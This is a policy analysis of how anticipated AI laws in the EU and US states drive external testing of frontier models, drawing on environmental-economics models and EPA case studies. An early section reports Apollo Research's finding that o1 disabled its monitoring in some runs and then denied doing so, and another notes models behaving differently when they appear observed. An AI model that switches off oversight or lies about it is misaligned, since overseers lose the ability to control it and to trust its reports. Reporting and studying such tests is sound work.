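# How expected legal duties shape external evaluation at frontier AI developers

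## External evaluation and the laws developers were expecting

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards by people outside the company that built it. It matters mostly at frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta built the freely downloadable Llama models, and xAI makes Grok. Since about 2023, some of these companies have let outsiders test some of their models before release. In the same years, lawmakers in Brussels, Washington, London and several US states announced duties that touch on such testing, often long before any regulator could enforce them. The companies may have allowed outside testing because they expected these laws, but they were also under several other pressures to do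 so.

### What an outside evaluator does

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length in hidden text before it answers. Four outside organisations tested it before its release. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that models can finish on their own. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and was called the US AI Safety Institute when it tested o1.

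Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) describe Apollo's method in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The researchers put the model in a simulated office job, pressed it to pursue a goal above everything else, and gave it tools for reading and changing files. In one file the model would read that a monitoring system was restricting what it could do. Another file held the setting that switched the monitoring off. The researchers ran the scenario many times, counted the runs in which the model changed the setting, and questioned the model afterwards.

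OpenAI published Apollo's results in o1's system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs. When Apollo interviewed it after scheming of this kind, 99% of the time it denied having done anything. Apollo thought o1 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it was too weak an agent, but Apollo had not designed the tests to measure that risk.

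It is unclear how far such numbers can be trusted. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, kept the tasks fixed and varied the user's apparent identity. The model's answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they make it harder to learn how a model behaves when nobody is checking.

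Apollo's test was pre-deployment, meaning before public release, though a company's own staff may well be using a model by then. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), giving a model to an outsider primarily for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not have to publish the report required with each release. The New York and Illinois laws have the same exception.

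### Testing a model, auditing a company, reporting to government

An audit, in the narrow sense, checks whether a company follows its own safety rules or the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which are a company's written protocols for managing catastrophic risk. To do this, the auditor reads unredacted documents, assesses internal controls and signs a report. The audit provisions don't require anyone to run the model. A developer whose framework allowed a result like Apollo's could in principle pass if it had followed that framework.

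SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers can do these assessments themselves, without involving an outside evaluator.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still a bill, contains an audit, reporting duties and a third kind of requirement, under which the very largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation. The government licenses or designates these organisations to assess AI developers. The organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The amount of hands-on testing would depend on the methods each organisation proposes when it applies for its licence.

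Ordinary usage blurs these distinctions. The Center for Democracy and Technology uses "third-party assessment" for assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying, and Krywko uses "auditors" for people whose work would include probing models. So a claim that a law "requires third-party assessment" leaves unclear whether any outsider will interact with the model.

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold but sets its tiers by revenue and AI spending over three years: $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending for a large developer, and $5 billion and $10 billion for a very large one.

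### What developers could expect, and when

After lawmakers adopt a rule, the duty starts to apply on the binding date, and a regulator can begin to penalise breaches on the enforcement date. The EU AI Act's binding date for new general-purpose models was August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information, demand access to a model or order a recall until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Code in the table is the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act.

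| Expected duty | Announced | Adopted | Binding | Enforceable | Does it require an outside evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order | July 2023 | October 30, 2023 | January 2024 | No final rule before revocation on January 20, 2025 | No; developers report their own test results |
| EU AI Act and the Code | April 2021 | June 2024; Code July 2025 | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 | Act: no. Code: yes, with exceptions |
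| SB 53 (California) | January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | No; developers disclose how far outsiders took part |
| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | No; developers disclose how far outsiders took part |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | May 2026 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; audit January 1, 2028 | Same dates | Yes, to audit the company |
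| FRONTIER Act bill (US) | June 4, 2026 | Pending | Audit one year after enactment | Same date | Yes, to audit the company; a licensed verifier for the largest |
| Promised UK bill | July 17, 2024 | No bill | No date | No date | Unknown; no text |

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced a clause that would have started the law ninety days after it was enacted. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) give the same date, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* wrongly gives July 1, 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says July 7, but this discrepancy makes no practical difference. The law's staggered start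 does make a practical difference. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a state disclosure requirement and the whistleblower rules begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The "announced" column is the least certain, because legislators can add a duty to a bill long after it is introduced. A database search would date SB 315 to January 2025, when the bill made technical changes to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Senators replaced the whole text before passing it on May 21, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added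 them in talks that ended in December 2023. California's SB 53 started as a statement of intent, and its author added the disclosure duties in July 2025.

The laws developers expected were not always enacted. In July 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly amended SB 53 to require annual third-party audits from 2030, but the version the governor signed did not include that requirement. The law firm ZwillGen notes that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had also required such audits. A developer planning ahead in the summer of 2025 therefore had decent grounds to expect compulsory audits in California, which a review of enacted statutes alone would not show.

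Expectations about the FRONTIER Act must be weaker still. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on July 23, 2026. When its sponsors released a discussion draft of a broader bill in June, Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The FRONTIER Act would also preempt state law, meaning that federal law would displace it. (Under floor preemption, only weaker state laws are displaced.) The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the preemption clause targets. A company preparing for its Illinois audit in 2028 therefore has to allow for the chance that Congress will replace the audit requirement first.

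### Why early testing is hard to explain

When o1 was released in December 2024, the EU's duties were eight months from binding. A company that wanted a working routine by the time they did had reason to start. That would be anticipatory compliance, which means doing what a rule will or may require before it binds.

But o1 was also more capable than the models before it, and OpenAI needed to know what it would do, since a nasty surprise after release would hurt the company under any legal regime. Outside testing could also help its reputation. Testers' names in a system card can reassure business customers, staff and journalists, and Anthropic was publicising similar tests. Governments had also asked for testing, and OpenAI had signed a voluntary agreement with the US institute that August. Nobody outside the company can tell from the system card which of these reasons led to the testing,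 and quite possibly nobody inside could say how much each one mattered.

Exact dates give only limited help in identifying why a developer expanded external testing. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 on May 29, 2026. A few days later, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The House discussion draft followed on June 4. A developer that invited in more testers that summer could have been responding to the state duty, the federal request, a possible federal duty, or its newest model's recent behavior in the laboratory.

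Legislators can also write an existing industry practice into law (codification), in which case the practice causes the rule. Legislators in California and New York openly did some of this. Both laws contain a finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice", and both let a developer meet its disclosure duty in a system card, which companies were already publishing. These findings concern frameworks, so they are only indirect evidence about outside testing. However, OpenAI had given outside testers early access to GPT-4 by March 2023, before the EU had agreed its rules for general-purpose models.

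Companies sometimes offer more than any statute requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish, subject to some redactions. According to Krywko, Amodei's stated aim was to make a slowdown in AI capabilities verifiable. The offer goes beyond the Illinois audit, so the audit alone cannot explain it, although an executive who expected tougher rules later might make the same offer.

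### What different evidence can add

SB 53 requires only disclosure, so a developer that hires outside testers is not doing so because SB 53 requires it. The published record of tests can show whether outside testing grew before the laws became binding, but it covers only the testing that developers disclose. Once a law requires companies to state how far outsiders took part, they will report more testing even if the amount of testing stays the same.

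The most informative cases are probably those in which an expected duty was dropped, delayed or challenged. If developers kept inviting testers after Trump revoked the 2023 order, or while the British bill failed to appear, then those duties were not their only reason for doing so. But there are only a few such cases, and usually something else changed in the same months.

Comparing companies and regions that face different laws holds the general state of the technology roughly constant. But developers tend to sell the same model everywhere, so a European duty may change how they test a model sold in Texas. This is one form of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU standards beyond Europe through companies' choices or other countries' laws.

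Formal theory can show when a firm benefits from acting before a rule takes effect, which helps researchers decide what evidence to look for, but it cannot show that OpenAI or Anthropic reasoned that way. Studies of other industries can draw on many firms and long data series. Their weak point is the analogy to AI, because a company that cuts emissions ahead of a limit usually knows the limit, whereas AI developers have been preparing for standards that are still unfinished.

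Drafting records can help test for codification by showing whether a clause appeared first in a company's policy or in a bill. They can also help establish whether companies that complied early gained a say in the final rules. If developers wanted outside tests but could not find qualified people to run them, testing would stay flat however firmly they expected the law. Data on the supply of evaluators help distinguish such a shortage from a lack of response to the expected law. The California committee that wanted audits put them off until 2030 because the AI auditing industry was too young to meet the demand.

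## Theory: why firms comply before a rule binds

The formal models most relevant to early testing come from environmental economics, where researchers asked why companies cut pollution before any law required it. None of these models is about AI, so their results apply to AI developers only where their assumptions also hold. The models build on a simple calculation that a single company could make.

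### A developer that cannot influence the law

Suppose a developer expects a legal duty to use external evaluators and cannot change the law. Setting up testing early costs E = 4 (all numbers here are illustrative), which covers contracts, staff time and secure access for the testers. If the duty arrives, an unprepared developer pays R = 16 for rushed work, a late release and perhaps a fine, while a prepared developer still pays M = 6. Early testing may also bring other benefits, V, such as finding a dangerous flaw or reassuring a customer.

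If p is the probability that the duty arrives, waiting costs 16p on average, while acting early costs 4 + 6p − V. The developer therefore acts early if

p(R − M) + V > E

which with these numbers means 10p + V > 4. When V = 0, p must exceed 0.4. When V = 1, it must exceed 0.3. When V is above 4, the developer tests even if it is sure that no law will come. That last case is awkward for anyone studying real companies, because a developer with V = 5 that ignores the law and a developer with V = 0 that half expects it will both invite testers in.

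Lawmakers or courts can also remove a duty after it is adopted. Let p now be the chance of adoption, and suppose an adopted duty has a 30% chance of being removed before it binds. The expected saving from being ready then drops from 10 to 7, so p must exceed 0.57 for early preparation to be worthwhile.

Delay matters for two reasons. First, a saving that comes two years later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it shrinks to about 8.3, which raises the threshold to 0.48. Second, delay lets the developer wait to see whether the duty becomes law, and this effect can be much larger. If the developer can wait until the duty is certain and then prepare for the same 4, it never spends money on a law that fails, so with V = 0 it has no reason to start now. If preparing late would cost 8, perhaps because good evaluators are booked up, starting now is better once p exceeds 0.5.

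An easy exemption can remove the incentive to test early. Suppose an unprepared developer can claim one that cuts its bill from 16 to 8. Being prepared then saves only 2, so spending 4 on early testing is not worthwhile at any p. If only half of such claims succeed, the expected saving is 6 and early testing pays once p exceeds 0.67.

| Situation | p must exceed, if V = 0 | p must exceed, if V = 1 |
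|---|---|---|
| No complications | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 30% chance of repeal after adoption | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Two-year delay, costs discounted at 10% a year | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Late preparation possible at a cost of 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Late preparation possible at a cost of 4 | Never worthwhile | 0.75 |
| Exemption for half of unprepared developers | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Exemption for all unprepared developers | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

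So a developer that does nothing for a year after a law passes may still firmly believe that the law will bind. It may just have enough time to comply later. The calculation also leaves out how the developer's conduct might affect the law itself. That effect is hard to ignore for a company with a large market share, or for one of only five or six companies that a law would cover.

### Agreements made under a threat

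Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter who can sign a voluntary agreement. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a law. The polluter will sign if the agreement costs no more than the law would, multiplied by the probability that the law passes. If a law would cost it 10 and has an even chance of passing, it will sign any agreement that costs up to 5.

The regulator will similarly refuse an agreement that delivers less, on balance, than it expects from leaving the matter to the legislature. But an agreement lets the firm choose its own methods, so the same cut in pollution costs less than it would under a law, and the two sides can share the savings. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) shows that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides.

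How strict a voluntary agreement is depends on who has the bargaining power. A regulator who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will push the firm to the highest cost it would accept, which is 5 in this example. A firm that can make such an offer will give the regulator barely enough to keep it from walking away. This is why *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) has the subtitle "Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?" If the law becomes more likely, the firm will accept a higher cost, up to 8 at p = 0.8. In general, a stronger threat leads to larger cuts in pollution, and a strong enough threat can produce the socially best level, but this isn't guaranteed.

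When several firms are involved, each is tempted to free-ride by letting the others do the work that keeps legislators satisfied. If enough firms hold back, there is no agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint target or face an emissions tax, and found that a sub-group of firms still has an incentive to take part. Presumably each member of the group knows that the agreement could collapse without it, while the firms outside benefit without contributing.

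Some frontier AI developers invite outside testers and others mostly don't, which is consistent with the model. But this is weak evidence for it, because developers also differ in how much they gain from testing itself, and those differences alone would produce the same split.

The model also takes the threat of regulation as given, but a voluntary government programme can weaken that threat. Thomas Lyon, an economist who co-wrote two of the models below, makes this point about US energy programmes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation* magazine, 2003). If an industry expects the government to follow a defeated bill with a programme that offers free advice and good publicity, it has more reason to fight the bill and less reason to act on its own. The federal government has already offered AI developers voluntary reviews, so a developer could reasonably expect another such offer if Congress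 fails to pass the FRONTIER Act.

### Doing just enough to keep opponents at home

An industry can also act without signing anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the expense of getting a law passed. Consumers or campaigners have to organise, raise money and lobby, and they will do so only if they expect to gain more than they spend.

Suppose a campaign would cost 3 and win the campaigners a rule worth 5 to them. They would go ahead. But if the industry first fixed enough of the problem that a rule would add only 2.9 to what the campaigners already had, they would not campaign. The industry has no reason to do more than this, because further improvements would cost money and the campaign has already been prevented. If campaigning becomes cheaper, the industry has to do more to prevent it, and at some point it may prefer to risk a rule.

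In this theory, firms deter their political opponents by making them better off, whereas the established firms that economists had long studied usually keep newcomers out of a market by making entry less attractive. That is why Lyon, in his Regulation article, thinks the public is unlikely to lose. Citizens who find the industry's effort inadequate can still campaign later with the money they saved. As an example of a whole industry protecting itself, Lyon cites Responsible Care, the safety programme that American chemical manufacturers set up after the toxic gas leak at Bhopal, India, partly to forestall government intervention.

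The idea that firms act early to head off a law fits external evaluation less well than it fits a factory filter. A filter stays in place after public pressure fades, but a developer can invite testers for one release and drop them at the next, and legislators know this. Testing should therefore deter a law only when the developer has made stopping difficult, for example through a long contract or a published commitment. A developer that wanted to head off a law would have good reason to make such promises in public.

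### When a leader's commitment weakens the rule

The models so far treat the industry's interests as roughly shared. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) drops that assumption. It models two firms, one selling a better product than the other, in a market where consumers differ in how much they will pay for quality, which can include environmental performance.

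The gap in quality protects both firms' profits. Customers who care a lot about quality buy from the leader and the rest buy the cheaper product, so neither firm has to cut its price very far. A minimum quality standard narrows the gap. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), an earlier version of the work, shows that when the regulator moves first, both firms raise quality, prices fall and sales rise. Society as a whole is better off, but industry profits drop because the products are more alike.

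The leader would therefore like a lower standard, and it can get one by committing to a level of quality before the regulator acts. The regulator then has to take that level as given and choose the best standard around it, which the leader anticipates when it commits. In equilibrium the regulator sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and welfare falls. Lutz and colleagues conclude that long delays between a legislature's mandate and the detailed rules are dangerous, because they give the leader time to commit first.

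The EU published the Code thirteen months after adopting the AI Act. In that time, a developer could have established a moderate testing routine, and the drafters would then have found it hard to require more. The drafting records would be the place to check whether any developer did so.

In this model, the regulator knows the firms' costs and makes the best decision it can in the circumstances. The leader influences that decision by changing the circumstances, so nobody has to deceive the regulator.

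### When a leader's example tightens the rule

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, reaches the opposite result. He notes that stricter regulation often follows voluntary action, and that some companies that went beyond the law had lobbied for tougher rules. Firms that only wanted to avoid regulation would not lobby for it.

His model also has two firms, but they sell the same product. Each can use a dirty technology, which harms other people, or a clean one, which costs more. Going clean costs firm 1 an extra θ per unit of output. It costs firm 2 more than that, θ + c, because firm 1 has some advantage such as a patent. The firms know whether θ is high or low and the government does not. The game has two periods:

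1. Firm 1 chooses the clean or the dirty technology while no rule applies. Firm 2 stays dirty, since it has nothing to gain from a stricter rule.
2. The government sees what firm 1 did, revises its opinion of θ and decides whether to make the clean technology compulsory for both.

A firm may switch to cleaner production early, at a loss, to persuade the government that a rule would be cheap to meet. If the government then adopts the rule, the firm's costs rise but its rival's rise more, and the firm takes some of the rival's sales. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs.

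This works only under four conditions. Firm 1 must profit from the rule even though it raises the firm's costs. The rule must be good for society if θ is low and bad if θ is high, since otherwise the government would not care what it learned. The government must start out pessimistic enough that it would not regulate without new information. And firm 1 must put enough weight on second-period profits. The first condition also explains why firm 1 can't persuade the government by announcing that compliance costs little. Firm 1 would want the rule whether θ was high or low, so the government would learn nothing about θ from the announcement.

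Firm 1's gain from going clean early can be written as

zδ(profit under the rule − profit now) − (profit now − profit when clean alone)

where z is the probability that the government responds with a rule and δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples the low value of θ is 0, the high value is 1/8, and c is 1/4, on a scale where the highest price any customer would pay is 1. If θ is low, his formulas imply that the rule raises firm 1's profit by 56% and cuts firm 2's by 75%. Going clean early costs firm 1 nothing in that case, so it always does it.

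If θ is high, the rule would still raise firm 1's profit by 27%, but going clean alone would first cost it 44% of one period's profit. High-cost firms therefore have a reason to imitate low-cost ones only if δ is above 1.65. Below that level, a high-cost firm never goes clean early, so the government can treat going clean early as a reliable sign of low costs and regulates exactly when it should.

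Suppose δ is 2, the government starts with a 20% belief that θ is low, and it would regulate if that belief rose above 50%. (These three figures are illustrative, not Denicolò's.) A high-cost firm then goes clean a quarter of the time. When the government sees a clean firm, its belief that θ is low therefore rises to exactly 50%, and it regulates in about 82% of those cases. In about 16% of all cases, society gets a rule it would be better off without. Denicolò calls this over-overcompliance. Under the same conditions, there is another equilibrium in which no firm goes clean early and the government never regulates, but he considers it less reasonable.

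In his second example, a possible newcomer can cover its cost of entry under the old rules but not under the strict one, so the established firm switches to clean production to keep it out. The revenue thresholds in the state AI laws make it harder to keep newcomers out this way, because a start-up does not have to meet the heavier duties while it is trying to enter.

Denicolò gives two real cases. In 1992 California adopted strict rules for gasoline. The refiners' association opposed them, but Arco, the largest refiner, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base the standard on it. The second case is DuPont, which led the world in making chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. By the 1980s they had become a low-margin commodity, and DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes. In March 1988, as Lyon recounts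 in Regulation, DuPont offered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons altogether by 1999. At that point governments had agreed only to halve production. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000.

Both stories fit the model, but they give it little support because authors choose illustrations that fit. New evidence of ozone damage also came out in March 1988 and might have led governments to tighten the treaty whatever DuPont did.

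### Which way the influence runs

In both models, a leader acts before the government does. The government then sets a weaker rule than it otherwise would have in Lutz and colleagues' model, and a stricter one in Denicolò's. The difference comes mainly from how a strict rule affects the leader's profits. In Lutz and colleagues' model, the leader profits from being visibly better than its rival, and a rule that makes the rival improve takes that advantage away. In Denicolò's, customers see no difference between the products, and the rule gives the leader a cost advantage.

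The signal has no effect if the regulator already knows what compliance costs, because it then learns nothing from a leader's example. Lutz and colleagues assume from the start that a standard is coming and ask how strict it will be, whereas in Denicolò's model there would be no new rule without the signal.

The kind of rule a developer wants on external evaluation depends largely on how much its customers value testing. If banks and hospitals pay more for a model that outsiders have tested, compulsory testing for everyone would cost the leading tester some of its premium, so it should want a lenient rule. If customers hardly notice, testing is mostly an expense. A developer that already has the staff, contracts and secure systems would spend less on it than a rival starting from nothing, and might welcome a strict rule. Both could be true of one company in different parts of its business.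 The leader may instead have higher costs than its rivals, because it has the most capable models and the most to test. In that case, neither explanation fits well.

AI looks closer to Denicolò's case in terms of what governments know, because legislators have had little idea what a thorough outside test of a frontier model costs or how long it delays a release. A developer that ships on time after such a test shows them that testing need not cause a delay, which they could not easily learn from a lobbyist.

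A company that wants to avoid a stricter rule may hide how cheaply it could comply. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* analyzes the choice such a firm faces. It can do as little as the rest of the industry, which preserves its chance of lenient treatment if a rule arrives. It can also do more, which lowers the risk of a rule but reveals that compliance is cheap for it. The analysis assumes that activists cannot challenge the regulator's leniency in court. Applied to AI, it would mean that a developer that publishes little testing might find testing easy.

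Governments can encourage companies to act early by promising them credit for it. Lyon describes a US promise that companies cutting greenhouse gases early would receive credit if Congress ever made cuts compulsory. In the worked example, a credit that lowered M from 6 to 2 would lower the threshold for early testing from 0.4 to 0.29. The promise also gives companies that act early a reason to want the law, because their credits are worthless without it. A developer that has spent heavily on following the Code is in a somewhat similar position, since part of the benefit is an easy way to show compliance with the AI Act.

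### Vague laws and laws that never come

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a process that, unlike these models, does not require anyone to calculate. Her main example was American employment discrimination law, which left it unclear what an employer had to do. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel specialists spread these from firm to firm until they looked like what any responsible employer would have. Judges and regulators then began to treat having them as a sign of compliance, often without checking closely whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law governs help to determine what the law means.

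Officials can fill in a statute's meaning from what companies already do, which, unlike codification, requires no change to the statute. A regulator who has to decide whether a developer's outside testing was adequate will probably look at other developers' system cards. If most of them describe two weeks of limited access, two weeks may come to count as adequate, even if nobody has shown that it is enough time to find a serious problem.

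The legal scholar Guy Halfteck wrote about legislators who threaten to pass a law unless an industry changes its practices, then drop the bill once it does. In his account, the threat is itself a form of regulation, and its effects would not appear in a count of enacted statutes. The political scientists Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert worked with a related idea, the shadow of hierarchy. An industry regulates itself more readily when it believes that the state would otherwise impose measures of its own.

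In Segerson and Miceli's model, p, the probability of legislation, plays much the same role, but the political version draws attention to what determines p. For the threat to work, legislators need the votes to pass a law, and companies need to know what would satisfy the legislators. A government that could legislate easily may not bother to bargain, while one without a majority can't threaten much. A developer in London could take the promised British bill seriously but still not know whether outside testing would help, because there is no text to read.

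### What each account predicts for AI developers

All of these accounts allow for more testing before a rule binds, so a rise in testing cannot distinguish between them. They differ more on who tests, what developers ask lawmakers for, and what happens when an expected duty disappears. The table extends these accounts to external evaluation, and some entries, especially in the last column, are inferences not found in the original papers.

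| Account | Who tests early, and how much | What developers want from lawmakers | If the expected duty disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple preparation | Those facing high costs if unprepared; more as the last practical starting date nears | Nothing in particular | Testing falls wherever its other benefits are small |
| Segerson and Miceli | Those that sign agreements, which get stricter as a law becomes likelier; some stay out | An agreement in place of a law | Agreements lapse or soften |
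| Maxwell and colleagues | Much of the industry, and only enough to quiet its critics | No law | Testing stops growing, and falls if stopping is cheap |
| Lutz and colleagues | The leader, at a moderate level, before officials write the standard | A standard no stricter than the leader's own practice | Testing continues for as long as the commitment holds |
| Denicolò | The developer with the lowest costs, where the government can see it | A stricter rule, which its rivals oppose | The developer stops, unless it expects another chance at a rule |
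| Edelman | Many developers, in similar-looking documents whose substance varies | Acceptance of existing procedures as compliance | Procedures survive, because staff and habits remain |
| Halfteck; Héritier and Eckert | Those that a credible threat would reach, even if no bill passes | Relief from the threat | Testing falls once nobody believes the threat |

The lobbying column needs the most care. A developer that publicly supports a bill may want a strict rule that hurts its rivals, or a mild rule that blocks a stricter one, as could happen when a federal bill would preempt state law. To tell these motives apart, a researcher has to compare the wording the developer asked for with the draft under consideration at the time.

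Denicolò concedes that when a strict rule follows voluntary action, the firms may have tried and failed to prevent it, or may have prevented an even stricter one. Developers may therefore have weakened a law even if it requires more outside testing than they were doing before it passed.

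## What studies of other industries found

Economists have tested some of these models on American factories, mainly because factories have good records. Since the late 1980s, manufacturers with ten or more employees have had to report their releases of about 320 toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Researchers can use it to check whether companies cut pollution when a stricter rule was possible but not yet adopted.

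### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Each had to file a plan, but the EPA could not penalise a company that missed its target or dropped out.

In the preliminary conference paper *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, Bi and Khanna (2008) point out that Congress classed the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990. Companies could therefore expect compulsory technology standards later, and some had reason to start early whether or not they joined the programme.

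Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59% at companies that joined the programme and by 43% at companies that did not. Some of this 16-point gap may have nothing to do with the programme, because a company that was already planning to cut its releases could join with little extra effort and get good publicity.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, tried to correct for this in the chemical industry. They found that the prospect of avoiding later costs from liability and compulsory regulation gave companies a strong incentive to join the program. Joining led to a statistically significant fall in chemical releases between 1991 and 1993, which later authors put at a little under 19%. Joining also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, as one would expect if they were spending early to avoid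 larger costs later.

Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disagreed. (This is Neha Khanna, not Damon's co-author Madhu Khanna.) They studied companies in 19 industry groups and concluded that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 was an independent trend. Once they allowed for the general year-to-year decline, the effect of joining disappeared.

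Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, also allowed for the general decline and still found a large effect. They followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995. They first estimated how factors such as size, past inspections and research spending affected a company's likelihood of joining. Then they compared changes in releases, correcting for hidden traits that might make a company both join and clean up. They estimated that joining cut a company's releases by over 45% of their 1990 level.

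Between 70% and 85% of that cut came in 1992, the first full year. That seems fast for a programme that worked mostly by getting companies to write plans. Innes and Sam's correction should remove the effect of cuts already under way, but only if they correctly modelled the decision to join.

Studies of individual plants have not settled the question. In Bi and Khanna's data, only 1,033 of the 5,832 plants owned by participating companies made their own commitment. Their draft found that releases fell 35% faster each year at those plants than at others, and that only plants that joined in the first year made significant cuts. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program on toxic releases* (2012), also found faster cuts at participating plants, but a weaker effect when it counted participation by company.

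Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had all joined the voluntary program. Plants that made their own commitment cut pollution no more than plants that didn't. The comparison would miss any effect the program had by leading head offices to order cuts at both kinds of plant.

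An international treaty explains part of the fall in releases, because it was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals for damaging the ozone layer. According to EPA figures in Bi and Khanna's draft, these two made up about 14% of the 1988 total and fell by 86%, while the other 15 fell by 40%. On those numbers, about a quarter of the reduction came from chemicals that companies had to give up anyway.

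The argument about the programme is separate from the argument about expected law. The technology standards would apply to companies whether or not they joined, so expecting those standards would have pushed down releases in both groups. Comparing the groups therefore cancels out most of that effect. Vidovic and Khanna's independent trend could reflect expected law, but it could equally reflect better technology or companies' embarrassment after the first public figures came out in 1989.

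### Larger cuts where campaigners were stronger

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett looked more directly for the effect of a threatened law. Their model implies that an industry will clean up more where it is easier to campaign for a law. They measured the threat by the membership of conservation groups in each American state, and found that toxic releases fell faster in states with more members.

A state with many conservationists may also have residents who prefer greener products, managers who care more about pollution, and tougher existing rules. Statewide totals cannot separate the effects of these factors from the effect of fearing a new law.

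Innes and Sam repeated the test on individual companies, using membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, in the states where each company had plants. Companies whose states had 10% more members per head released about 3% less pollution, after controlling for company size, inspections and several other factors. The estimate is barely statistically significant at the loosest standard economists normally use.

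In their results, Sierra Club membership also made companies more likely to join the 33/50 programme. But in a later study by Bi and Khanna, which Vidovic and Khanna describe, individual plants in states with more Sierra Club members were less likely to join, perhaps because a sceptical audience is quicker to accuse a company of greenwashing. So the evidence that political pressure reduces pollution is reasonable but not strong, and the evidence that it gets companies to join voluntary programmes is weaker.

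### Metal finishers and a rule that never applied to them

The American metal-finishing industry, which plates and coats metal parts, is probably the closest parallel to an AI developer waiting for a law. The EPA proposed new limits on the industry's wastewater in 1995 and a stricter version in 2001. The final rule, issued in 2003, exempted metal finishers altogether because the EPA's analysis suggested that the limits would force half of the independent shops to close.

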